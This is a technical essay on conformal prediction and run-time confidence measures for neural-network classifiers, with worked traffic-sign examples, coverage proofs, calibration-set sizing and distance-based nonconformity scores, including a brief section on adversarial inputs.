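# Confidence Levels for Neural-Network Predictions in Operation, and Their Limits Under Attack

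## What a confidence level attached to a prediction is for

A neural network classifier gives an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. An operation-time assurance measure is a second computation that runs alongside the network while the system is in use and attaches a confidence level to each prediction. The confidence level indicates how far an operator, or the rest of the system, can rely on that prediction. The measure computes it from past examples with known correct labels. The main method is conformal prediction, a statistical technique from the late 1990s.

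Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, trained a traffic-sign classifier on a German collection of 26,640 photographs in 43 classes. They set aside a tenth of the images for testing, and the network classified 96.5% of these correctly, which leaves about 93 mistakes in 2,664 images. Engineers can measure this average before the network is used in a car, but on the road the car's camera delivers one image at a time. As the chance that a single prediction is right, 96.5% is probably too low for a clean sign at ten metres and far too high for a sign half behind a branch at dusk. The average is also only an estimate from a sample, and the true error rate in operation is unknown.

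A confidence level for each image would let a self-driving car respond to doubtful readings. If its detection network is unsure whether there is an obstruction ahead, the car should give more weight to its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. Similarly, when a diagnostic network has low confidence, a doctor should take over the case. Both examples come from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

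Safety engineers have traditionally worked before deployment, through strict design processes and then testing. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, a research programme of the US defence department, started from the complaint that these methods assume a human in the loop and a system that stops learning once it is in use. Its goal was "continual assurance", in which engineers provide assurance provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate it in operation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) turns to run-time assurance because it is difficult to get enough assurance at design time. A confidence level computed in operation does not replace the earlier work, since it comes too late to repair a bad network, but tests before deployment cannot include the exact conditions the network will meet in use.

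### Why the network's own percentages will not do

The network already produces something that looks like a confidence level, so why compute another? For each class $i$ its last layer calculates a score $z_i$, the logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

For three classes with logits 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Doubling every logit raises the top probability to 0.997, and halving every logit lowers it to 0.736. The predicted class is the same in all three cases, so the network's accuracy is too. Accuracy therefore doesn't constrain the overall scale of the logits, which determines whether the car receives a confidence of 74% or 99.7%.

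Training determines how high a network's confidence levels are, and it tends to push them too high. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of 1998 design with a 110-layer one from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer one was more accurate but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. During part of the larger network's training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities on the same test data got worse. Miscalibration was worse with greater depth and width and with lighter regularisation (the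 restraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely), though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused it.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number $T$, fitted on labelled examples outside the training set. This deliberately applies the same kind of scaling as the halving and doubling above. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. An error of 0.09 means that confidence and accuracy differ by nine percentage points on average.

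Modern networks are commonly described as overconfident, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still gives this as the usual tendency, but measurements since Guo's study vary with the architecture and the images tested. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues found that vision transformers, which came after Guo's study, were better calibrated than their predecessors. They also found that the models best calibrated on familiar data tended to remain so on unfamiliar data. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested three newer image networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on the ImageNet photographs and found them *under*confident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's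 error to 0.016. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

An engineer cannot tell from a network's age or accuracy whether its confidence levels are too high or too low. Someone has to check them against labelled data from the intended use, and even this check tends to underestimate the problem. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the binned error understates true miscalibration, since confidences that are too high and too low can cancel inside a bin. An average over familiar images also cannot reveal overconfidence on inputs far from the training data, where the driver most needs a warning. The literature surveyed in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) identifies the piecewise-linear functions inside most current networks as a core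 reason for this overconfidence.

### Calibrated probability and coverage

An engineer who attaches "90%" to a prediction can mean either of two things, and they are easy to confuse.

One is a calibrated probability, a stated probability that matches the observed frequency. If the sign reader gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 of them should be right. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the stated confidence, perfect calibration requires

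$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The other is coverage, which concerns a set of answers. The user chooses an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$, called the significance level, and the measure returns a prediction set containing all the labels that remain plausible at that level. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, and the user wants it to be at least $1-\varepsilon$. Boursinos and Koutsoukos illustrate this with a photograph of a left-turn sign. At $\varepsilon = 0.002$ their method returned four labels, including "slippery road". At 0.01 it returned two, a left turn and one of the right-hand signs, and at 0.05 it returned only the left turn. The 99% set is larger than the 95% set because it has to contain the true label more often. Boursinos and Koutsoukos treat a set with several labels as grounds for an alarm.

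Coverage describes how often a procedure is right over many uses, which can differ from how confident one should be in a single case. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, illustrate this with bets. Before any data arrive, 19 to 1 are fair odds that a valid 95% set will contain the true label. Suppose there are only two possible labels. A set containing both is certain to be right and an empty set is certain to be wrong, so those odds are no longer fair once either set has been seen. A procedure can produce such sets and still be right 95% of the time. Shafer and Vovk still think the weaker coverage guarantee is worth having, because a full probability for each case would require knowledge that the user usually lacks.

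Calibration and coverage are also each easy to achieve on their own. A sign reader that reported "96.5%" for every image, clean or muddy, would be perfectly calibrated if it were right on 96.5% of images overall. A procedure that returned all 43 labels 99 times in 100, and no label the other time, would have exactly 99% coverage. To be useful, a confidence level must be correct in the long run and also either separate good images from bad ones or keep the label sets small.

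### Exchangeability

Past examples can support a confidence level only if the new input resembles them in some definite sense. Conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, the assumption that past and new examples were equally likely to arrive in any order.

Shafer and Vovk illustrate exchangeability with a bag of tiles. Joe writes each of his observations on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to Bill. If the tiles read 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, the numbers could have come in 30 distinct orders. Under exchangeability, Bill must give each order a probability of 1/30, so the chance that the last observation was a 4 is two in five.

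Independent draws from one unchanging source are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Suppose someone picks at random between two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, and tosses the chosen coin twice. The tosses are not independent, because the first gives information about the second. They are still exchangeable, because heads then tails is exactly as likely as tails then heads.

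For the car, the assumption means that today's image could just as well have been any one of the recorded images. If there are 99 recorded images and the network did not train on them, the new image has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being stranger than all the rest, on any fixed scale of strangeness. Conformal prediction bases its confidence levels on this counting argument. It needs no assumption about what road scenes look like or how good the network is (a poor network gives large sets, but they still have the stated coverage). It does need the new image to be interchangeable with the recorded ones, which is not the case if the recordings were made in summer and the new image was taken in snow.

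### From statistics to vehicles

Statisticians were attaching confidence levels to predictions long before neural networks. In 1935 R. A. Fisher showed how to compute, from past measurements alone, an interval that will contain the next one 95% of the time. Shafer and Vovk try his rule on 19 counts that Emanuel Czuber's students obtained in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn. The rule predicts a whole number from 10 to 23 for the next count, which was 16. Fisher's rule requires the measurements to follow a bell curve, and it uses no other information about the new case. In 1937 Jerzy Neyman interpreted the 95% as the method's probability of success, judged before the data are seen.

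Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and their colleagues replaced the assumption of a normal distribution with exchangeability. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, date the first work to a 1998 paper by Gammerman and co-authors and treat the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, as the milestone. Shafer and Vovk's 2008 tutorial says that conformal prediction "uses past experience to determine precise levels of confidence in new predictions". The method works with any predictor, including neural networks. In the original setting, the system predicts a label, learns the true label, and then predicts the next one. Shafer and Vovk regard the independence of successive errors as the main novelty. The errors are independent even though each prediction reuses the same growing record, so a user can expect to be right about 95%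 of the time within a single long run.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos, at Vanderbilt University and partly funded by DARPA, applied the method to vehicles and robots, calling it assurance monitoring. Slides by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the wider aim there as a design process that continues into operation. The 2020 work by Boursinos and Koutsoukos compares the network's internal representation of a new input with those of past inputs, since raw images are too large to compare quickly. Their 2021 follow-up, *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, trains the network to produce representations suited to these distance comparisons.

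The term "assurance measure" comes from another DARPA-funded group, which worked on an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023; first presented in 2019) defines it as a probabilistic quantification of some property one wants assured. For each camera image, the group predicted the error in the network's estimate of the aircraft's position. In conditions like those used to build the predictor, 91% of the actual errors fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, slightly below the 95% expected in theory.

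A year after that first presentation, the group moved from the network to the whole aircraft. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) computed the probability that the aircraft was within two metres of the centreline, with a forecast about two seconds ahead, and used it to issue commands to stop, slow down or continue. They distinguish an assurance measure, which expresses confidence that a property holds and will continue to hold, from an ordinary run-time monitor, which checks whether it holds now. An assurance measure can use the output of several monitors. Their Bayesian method depends on a model of how the aircraft moves, fitted to simulated taxiing. It lacks the distribution-free coverage of conformal prediction, but it gives a probability about the aircraft's position, which is what the operator cares about.

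### When someone chooses the inputs

Neither the 2020 sign experiments nor the taxiing simulations included an attacker. An attacker deliberately breaks exchangeability by constructing an input instead of drawing one from the same source as the calibration data.

How much harm an attack does depends on what the attacker knows and can reach. Some attackers see only the system's outputs, while others have the network's weights and perhaps the formula for the assurance measure. The simplest attack is to change the input by altering the sign or the pixels. An attacker with access to the engineers' files might instead tamper with the calibration set, the labelled examples that the engineers kept out of training and used to turn raw scores into confidence levels. This would distort the confidence level on every later prediction. If the measure keeps learning from labels that arrive after each prediction,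 false feedback can gradually have the same effect.

For attacks on inputs, researchers usually assume a limit. The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker is able to make, measured by a stated norm, which is a rule for the size of a change. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the assumption reads

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r.$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Under the maximum norm, a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255 lets the attacker change every number by up to 8, and a person would hardly notice. A black sticker on a sign changes a few of the numbers by much more than 8, so it exceeds that budget, and a guarantee stated for the maximum norm does not cover it. The budget is the defender's assumption about the attacker, and nobody has measured it.

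An attacker's knowledge matters most when it includes the defence, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive. If the classifier has no assurance measure, the attacker only has to change the label, and the change may not show in the softmax output. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis, reports image perturbations that cut accuracy drastically while softmax probabilities stayed high. If the classifier has an assurance measure, an adaptive attacker looks for an image that gets the wrong label and is also close to past examples of that label, so that the measure doesn't flag it. A defender who has tested only against attacks on the label has therefore learned little about how well the measure withstands adaptive attacks.

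## How past examples become a confidence level

Conformal prediction computes a confidence level by ranking a new input against past examples. For each possible label, it scores how strange the input would be with that label, then counts the past examples that were at least as strange.

The usual version for neural networks is split conformal prediction, also called inductive conformal prediction. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, credits it to Papadopoulos and co-authors, who proposed it in 2002 because the original method was slow.

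### The split procedure

1. The engineers divide their labelled examples into a training part and a calibration set of $n$ examples, and train the network on the training part only.
2. They choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an input with a proposed label fits past examples (higher is stranger), and compute it for every calibration example with its true label.
3. When a new input arrives, the system computes the same score for it with each possible label in turn.
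4. For each label, the system computes a p-value, which is the share of examples at least as strange as the new input with that label. The new input counts as one of the examples.
5. The prediction set consists of all labels whose p-value is greater than the significance level $\varepsilon$.

If $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the calibration scores and $S(x,y)$ is the score of the new input $x$ with the proposed label $y$, the p-value is

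$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S(x,y)\}}{n+1}.$$

Vovk's scores measure how well an example fits, so the inequality in his formula points the other way.

Suppose a sign reader must distinguish only three types of sign: left turn, right turn and slippery road. The score is 1 minus the softmax probability of the proposed label. This is one of many possible scores, chosen here for simplicity, and the choice strongly affects how large the sets are. The calibration set has 19 signs with scores, in increasing order, of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.33, 0.38, 0.46, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.90. For a new image, the network gives the three types probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01.

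| Proposed label | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.30 | 6 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| Right turn | 0.71 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| Slippery road | 0.99 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the prediction set contains the left turn and the right turn. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it contains only the left turn, and at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it is empty. The three p-values add up to 0.55. They need not add up to 1, because each comes from a separate comparison with the calibration set and is not the probability of a label.

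The engineers can compute a threshold once, before the car is in use, so the system doesn't have to repeat the count for every image. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ a label stays in the set if two or more calibration scores are at least as large as its own, which means its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, 0.76. In general the threshold is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, with $k = \lceil (1-\varepsilon)(n+1) \rceil$ (the brackets mean rounding up).

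The guarantee depends on the 1 in the numerator. Without it, any label with a score above all 19 others would have a p-value of 0, and the procedure would reject it even at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A new sign with its true label will have the highest of the 20 scores one time in twenty, so the actual error rate would be 5% when the user had asked for 1%.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof relies only on the symmetry of ranks. Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the new input with its true label. The network did not train on the new input or the calibration examples, so the same fixed function produces all $n+1$ scores. If the examples are exchangeable, the scores are too, and $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any rank among them.

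The procedure makes an error when the true label's p-value is at most $\varepsilon$. In the sign example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this happens when the new sign is one of the two strangest among the 20. The probability of that is 2/20, or exactly 10%.

For general $n$ and $\varepsilon$, an error means that no more than $\varepsilon(n+1)$ of the scores, counting $S_{n+1}$ itself, are as large as $S_{n+1}$. If no two scores are equal, exactly $\lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) \rfloor$ places in the ranking satisfy this condition (the brackets mean rounding down), and each place has probability $1/(n+1)$. Therefore

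$$\Pr(\text{error}) = \frac{\lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \varepsilon .$$

Rounding down removes less than 1 from the numerator, so coverage also has an upper bound:

$$1-\varepsilon \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the set contains the true label}) \;<\; 1-\varepsilon+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives exactly how far coverage exceeds the requested level. The excess is zero whenever $(1-\varepsilon)(n+1)$ is a whole number. With 19 calibration signs and $\varepsilon = 0.12$, this product is 17.6, and the procedure delivers 90% coverage when the user asked for 88%.

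The argument fails if the network has trained on the calibration images. Their scores would tend to be too low, so new signs would look strange by comparison and the set would leave out the true label too often.

Ties between scores don't weaken the lower bound, because they can only raise the true label's p-value, but they do remove the upper bound. Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 samples of 25 plants from a classic collection of 100 irises and predicted the species of the 25th plant from its sepal length, at the 92% level. With a score that measured the distance to the species average, the prediction sets contained the true species 918 times. With a nearest-neighbour score, which produced many more ties, they contained it 959 times, but 795 of the sets included both species, against 477 with the other score. Zeni and colleagues describe a "smoothed" p-value that breaks ties by counting only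 a random fraction of the tied scores, which makes the error probability exactly $\varepsilon$.

Zeni and colleagues point out that even random scores would give valid sets. For the three signs at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each label would then stay in the set 90% of the time, so the average set would contain 2.7 of the 3 labels.

### Confidence and credibility

For users who prefer not to choose $\varepsilon$ in advance, Shafer and Vovk suggest reporting two numbers with the top label. Its confidence is the highest level $1-\varepsilon$ at which the prediction set contains only that label. This level equals 1 minus the second-largest p-value. Its credibility is the largest p-value. In the sign example, the left turn has a confidence of 0.85 and a credibility of 0.35.

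If the top label is wrong, the true label's p-value can be at most the second-largest one. So, for any $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance, the probability that the top label is wrong *and* has a confidence of at least $1-\varepsilon$ is no more than $\varepsilon$. For example, at most 5% of all images can have a wrong label with a confidence of 95% or higher. The share of errors among the high-confidence images alone could be larger, so a confidence of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance that the sign is a left turn.

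Credibility, the largest p-value of any label, is low when an input fits no label well. The true label's p-value can't exceed it, so under exchangeability credibility is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. If it is that low much more often, something about the inputs has probably changed.

Both numbers depend on the score. In one of the iris samples, the 25th plant had a longer sepal than any of the other 24. Shafer and Vovk computed its species with three scores, and all three correctly favoured *versicolor*:

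| Score | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 92% | 32% |
| Distance to species average | 96% | 8% |
| Separating band (a support-vector machine) | 92% | 100% |

The confidence barely changed across the three scores, but the credibility of the same prediction ranged from 8% to 100%. Under the separating-band score, a very long sepal did not count as unusual because it lay on the correct side of the band. An alarm set at 10% credibility would have gone off for only one of the three scores.

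The softmax score in the sign example has a similar weakness. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least one third and the lowest of the three scores is at most 0.67. Two of the calibration scores are higher than that, so even a photograph of a cow gets a credibility of at least 0.15.

### How many calibration examples are enough

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. With 19 calibration signs this is 0.05, so at $\varepsilon = 0.04$ every set would contain all three labels. To exclude any label at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the engineers need at least 999 calibration examples. With exactly 999, the procedure rejects a label only if its score is higher than every calibration example's score.

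This is the minimum for getting an informative answer. Precision takes more data, because the 90% in the guarantee is an average over the calibration set, the new input and its label, as *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) explains. An engineer has only one calibration set, which fixes the threshold. The true coverage is then the share of future signs whose true-label score does not exceed that threshold, and it may be above or below 90%.

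How far off it is likely to be doesn't depend on the network or the data, as long as the examples are independent draws from one source and the scores have no ties. Replace each score by the share of all possible signs with lower scores. The replaced scores are then spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the originals looked like. The true coverage $C$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such uniform numbers, and this has a well-known distribution:

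$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (1-\varepsilon)(n+1) \rceil .$$

Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, the coverage from the proof above. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes a user's actual coverage as one draw from this distribution and the standard guarantee as constraining only its mean.

For the 19 signs at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the standard deviation of the true coverage is 0.065, and there is an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 0.80. With 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0095. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) gives about a 96% chance that the true coverage is then between 0.88 and 0.92. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) concludes that 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes.

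Closer tolerances require many more examples, because the spread shrinks only with the square root of $n$. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) tabulates the smallest calibration sets that keep the true coverage near 90% with a probability of at least 90%. Staying within 5 percentage points takes 90 examples, staying within 1 point takes 2,429, and staying within half a point takes 9,733.

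The advice to use 1,000 examples suits error rates around 10%, and I would not extend it to safety-critical levels. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the minimum of 999 examples, the average error rate is 0.1% as intended, but the formula gives a probability of about 14% that the true rate exceeds 0.2%.

Vovk gives a way to allow for an unlucky calibration set. The user names a tolerable error rate $E$ and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, then runs the procedure at a stricter $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

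$$\varepsilon \le E - \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \delta}{2n}} .$$

With 1,000 examples, a tolerable error rate of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, this means setting $\varepsilon = 0.061$. Vovk notes that the bound is crude, and his exact version, which uses the binomial distribution, allows about 0.085. Both values give larger prediction sets than $\varepsilon = 0.10$ would.

Measuring coverage on test data adds a second source of noise. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) treats it as negligible only with about a million or more test examples. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test images, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points around 90%, so a measurement of 88% is not evidence of a fault.

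### When the correct label arrives after each prediction

Full conformal prediction, the original algorithm for online use, where the correct label is revealed after each prediction, trains on every past example. To test a label, it adds the new input with that label to the past examples, scores every example against the others, and calculates the share of scores at least as large as the new example's.

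Fisher's rule predicted a next value from 10 to 23 for the 19 urn counts from Czuber's students. Shafer and Vovk added a candidate value $z$ to these counts as the 20th and scored each number by its distance from the average of all 20. At the 95% level, the algorithm rejects $z$ only if it lies farther from the average than all 19 counts. The remaining values run from 10 to about 23.8. For whole numbers, this is the same range Fisher obtained, but it no longer depends on a bell curve.

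With a neural network, scoring every example against the others generally means retraining it for each proposed label. A sign reader with 43 classes would need 43 training runs per image. The split version needs only one training run, but leaves less data for training.

Symmetry also makes successive errors independent in the online setting. Suppose we know which examples made up the first 100, but not their order, and we also know everything that came afterwards. Under exchangeability, each of the 100 is equally likely to have come last, so the probability of an error at step 100 is still $\varepsilon$, regardless of which later predictions were wrong. The same reasoning applies at every step, and with smoothed p-values the independence is exact. Shafer and Vovk ran a 95% predictor through 9,298 images of handwritten digits in random order, revealing each label after the prediction, and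 counted 470 errors, or 5.1%.

A split predictor with a fixed calibration set behaves differently, because all its predictions share the same threshold. If that threshold gives 88% coverage, the long-run error rate is 12%, however many images the car processes. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes a compromise in which the system adds each example to the calibration set after processing it. This avoids repeated training but still needs the correct labels, which a car does not receive for the signs it passes.

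### Conformal prediction as a hypothesis test

The p-value in the procedure is the p-value of a statistical test. In *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, Barber and Tibshirani (2025) write it as the result of a permutation test, which computes the share of all possible orders of the data in which some statistic is at least as large as in the actual order. Twenty examples have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. But if the statistic is the score of the last example, the test needs only the 20 scores, because each example comes last in exactly one twentieth of the orders. The p-value is then the share of the 20 scores that are at least as large as the score of the example that actually came last.

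Barber and Tibshirani use this view to unify several variants of the method in one theory. A user starts from some partial information about the data and assumes a probability distribution for the data given that information. In the standard method, the partial information is the unordered bag of examples, and the distribution makes all orders equally likely. Other choices lead to versions for data that are not exchangeable. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the error rate can exceed $\varepsilon$ by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and actual distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event.

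*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) adds two results, on universality and optimality. In earlier accounts, the hypothesis being tested was usually that the new label is $y$. Tibshirani and colleagues instead test the hypothesis that the whole data set, with $y$ filled in, is exchangeable. The label $y$ stays in the prediction set if the test does not reject that hypothesis.

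Universality means that any procedure with coverage of at least $1-\varepsilon$ under *every* exchangeable distribution must be a conformal predictor for some score. Randomly shuffling any 20 fixed examples gives an exchangeable distribution, so such a procedure can fail on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of their orders. We can give each order a score of 1 if the procedure fails on it and 0 if it succeeds. A permutation test with this score rejects exactly the orders on which the procedure fails, so the procedure is a conformal predictor.

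An engineer who wants coverage under exchangeability, with no further assumptions, can therefore choose only the score. The argument requires the shuffled data sets to be among the permitted distributions. Tibshirani and colleagues show that it fails for procedures that only have to work for independent draws, a narrower requirement.

The optimality result identifies the best score. Shafer and Vovk had already shown in 2008 that a conformal predictor can match or improve on any valid predictor that ignores the order of past examples and returns larger sets at higher confidence levels. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, for independent draws from a given source, the smallest sets on average come from the score

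$$S(x,y) = \frac{1}{p(y \mid x)},$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of label $y$ for input $x$, with ties broken at random. They do not present the result as new, and they point to closely related theorems by Hoff in 2023 and by Koning and van Meer in 2025.

Only the ranking of scores matters, and $1/p$ ranks examples in the same order as $1-p$, so the softmax score from the sign example would be optimal if the network's probabilities were the true ones. Even then, the sets would be smallest only on average. In a numerical example by Tibshirani and colleagues, the optimal score makes the average set smaller by covering the noisiest inputs less often. In practice the true probabilities are unknown, and the theorem does not estimate how much larger the sets become when the network's probabilities are wrong.

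## Comparing a new input with past ones inside the network

The theoretically best nonconformity score requires the true probability of each label, which nobody knows for road signs, so engineers choose a substitute. Some substitutes use the network's softmax probabilities. Others measure how far the new input is from labelled training examples.

The choice of score greatly affects the size of the prediction sets but not the coverage guarantee. In the 2020 traffic-sign test by Boursinos and Koutsoukos, at ε = 0.01, the prediction sets contained several labels for every image with a score that compared raw pixels, for 7.1% of images with a softmax score, and for 2.1% with a distance score computed inside the network. The error rates were 0%, 0.9% and 1.3%, respectively.

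### Scores from the softmax output

Let $\hat p_y$ be the softmax probability of the proposed label $y$, and let $K$ be the number of classes. Boursinos and Koutsoukos define three scores:

$$\text{hinge} = 1-\hat p_y, \qquad \text{margin} = \max_{j\neq y}\hat p_j-\hat p_y, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\left(\hat p_j-\mathbf 1[j=y]\right)^2 .$$

The margin is the highest probability among the other labels minus the probability of the proposed label $y$. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the network's probabilities and those of a network certain of $y$. For an image with probabilities of 0.70 for a left turn, 0.29 for a right turn and 0.01 for a slippery road, the margins for the three labels, in that order, are −0.41, 0.41 and 0.69, and the Brier scores are 0.06, 0.33 and 0.52.

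All three scores rank the labels of one image in the same order, but they can differ in which of two images they rank as stranger. The comparison with the calibration set depends on that ranking between images. For example, a label with a probability of 0.4 always has a hinge score of 0.6, but its margin is 0.2 if a single other label has the remaining 0.6 and −0.34 if ten other labels share it equally.

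Softmax scores need little memory because the system doesn't have to store training examples. Some miscalibration is also acceptable, since only the ranking of the scores matters. Temperature scaling therefore had a small and inconsistent effect in the 2020 tests. Scaling raised the share of signs with several labels from 7.1% to 8.8% and lowered the share for a wall-following robot from 58.6% to 52.2%, both with the margin score at ε = 0.01.

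### Scores from distances

A distance score needs a list of numbers for each input. This can be the raw input, or it can be an embedding, the list of numbers by which an inner layer of the network represents the input. Write $v$ for the new input's list and $d$ for the distance between two lists. Three scores are common:

- The **k-nearest-neighbour score** finds the $k$ training examples closest to $v$ and counts how many have a label other than $y$.
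- The **nearest-neighbour ratio** divides the distance from $v$ to the closest training example labelled $y$ by the distance to the closest example with any other label.
- The **nearest-centroid score** does the same with class averages. If $\mu_y$ is the average of all training embeddings with label $y$, the score is $d(v,\mu_y)\,/\,\min_{j\neq y} d(v,\mu_j)$.

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a new sign are four left turns and one right turn. The closest left turn is at distance 2, the closest right turn at 3 and the closest slippery-road sign at 8. The averages of these three classes are at distances 4, 5 and 10, in the same order.

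| Proposed label | k-nearest-neighbour (k = 5) | Nearest-neighbour ratio | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Right turn | 4 | 3/2 = 1.50 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| Slippery road | 5 | 8/2 = 4.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 |

These scores measure whether the nearest examples agree on a label, but not how near they are, so multiplying every distance by a hundred would change none of the scores. If the nearest neighbours of a cow photograph are all left-turn signs, the photograph gets the best possible count for "left turn".

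The search for neighbours must treat calibration examples and new inputs alike. Boursinos and Koutsoukos search the training set. Although the network has already fitted those examples, exchangeability is preserved because calibration and new images are both compared with the same fixed set. If a score uses averages of the calibration set, each calibration example must be left out of the average used to score it, as Boman (2026) notes in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*. Otherwise the calibration examples would look less strange than new ones.

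### Why embeddings work better than pixels

A traffic sign image resized to 96 by 96 pixels in three colours is a list of 27,648 numbers, while the embedding that Boursinos and Koutsoukos used in 2021 had 128 numbers. For about 19,180 training images, a search through the raw pixels has to handle 530 million stored numbers, compared with 2.5 million for the embeddings.

Pixels are also a poor measure of similarity. Two photographs of the same sign can differ in most of their pixels because of the lighting or the sign's position, while signs for different speed limits can be nearly identical except for a digit. A classifier has to remove these differences in lighting and position before its last layer can separate the classes, so images of the same sign tend to be close together in its later embeddings.

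The silhouette coefficient measures how well this works. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its class and $b$ its average distance to the examples of the closest other class. The silhouette is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

The silhouette coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that an example is closer on average to another class than to its own. On held-out traffic-sign images, the average was −0.23 for the raw images and 0.24 for embeddings from an ordinary classifier.

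### Training a network to measure distance

An ordinary classifier is trained only to separate the classes at its last layer. This training does not directly make each class form a compact cluster, which the centroid score requires. Boursinos and Koutsoukos therefore used two network designs trained directly on distances.

A siamese network consists of two copies of one network with identical weights. Each copy receives one training example, and the training penalty depends on the distance between the two embeddings $r_1$ and $r_2$. With $s=1$ for a pair from the same class and $s=0$ for a pair from different classes, the penalty is

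$$L = s\, d(r_1,r_2) + (1-s)\max\bigl(0,\; m-d(r_1,r_2)\bigr).$$

This pulls pairs from the same class together and pushes other pairs apart until they are a distance $m$ from each other. Beyond that margin the penalty is zero, so training concentrates on the pairs that are still too close. (The published formula has the flag reversed, which would push images of the same sign apart, but the accompanying explanation describes the version given here.)

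A triplet network uses three copies. They receive an anchor example, a second example of the same class and one of a different class, with embeddings $r$, $r^+$ and $r^-$:

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\; d(r,r^+)-d(r,r^-)+m\bigr).$$

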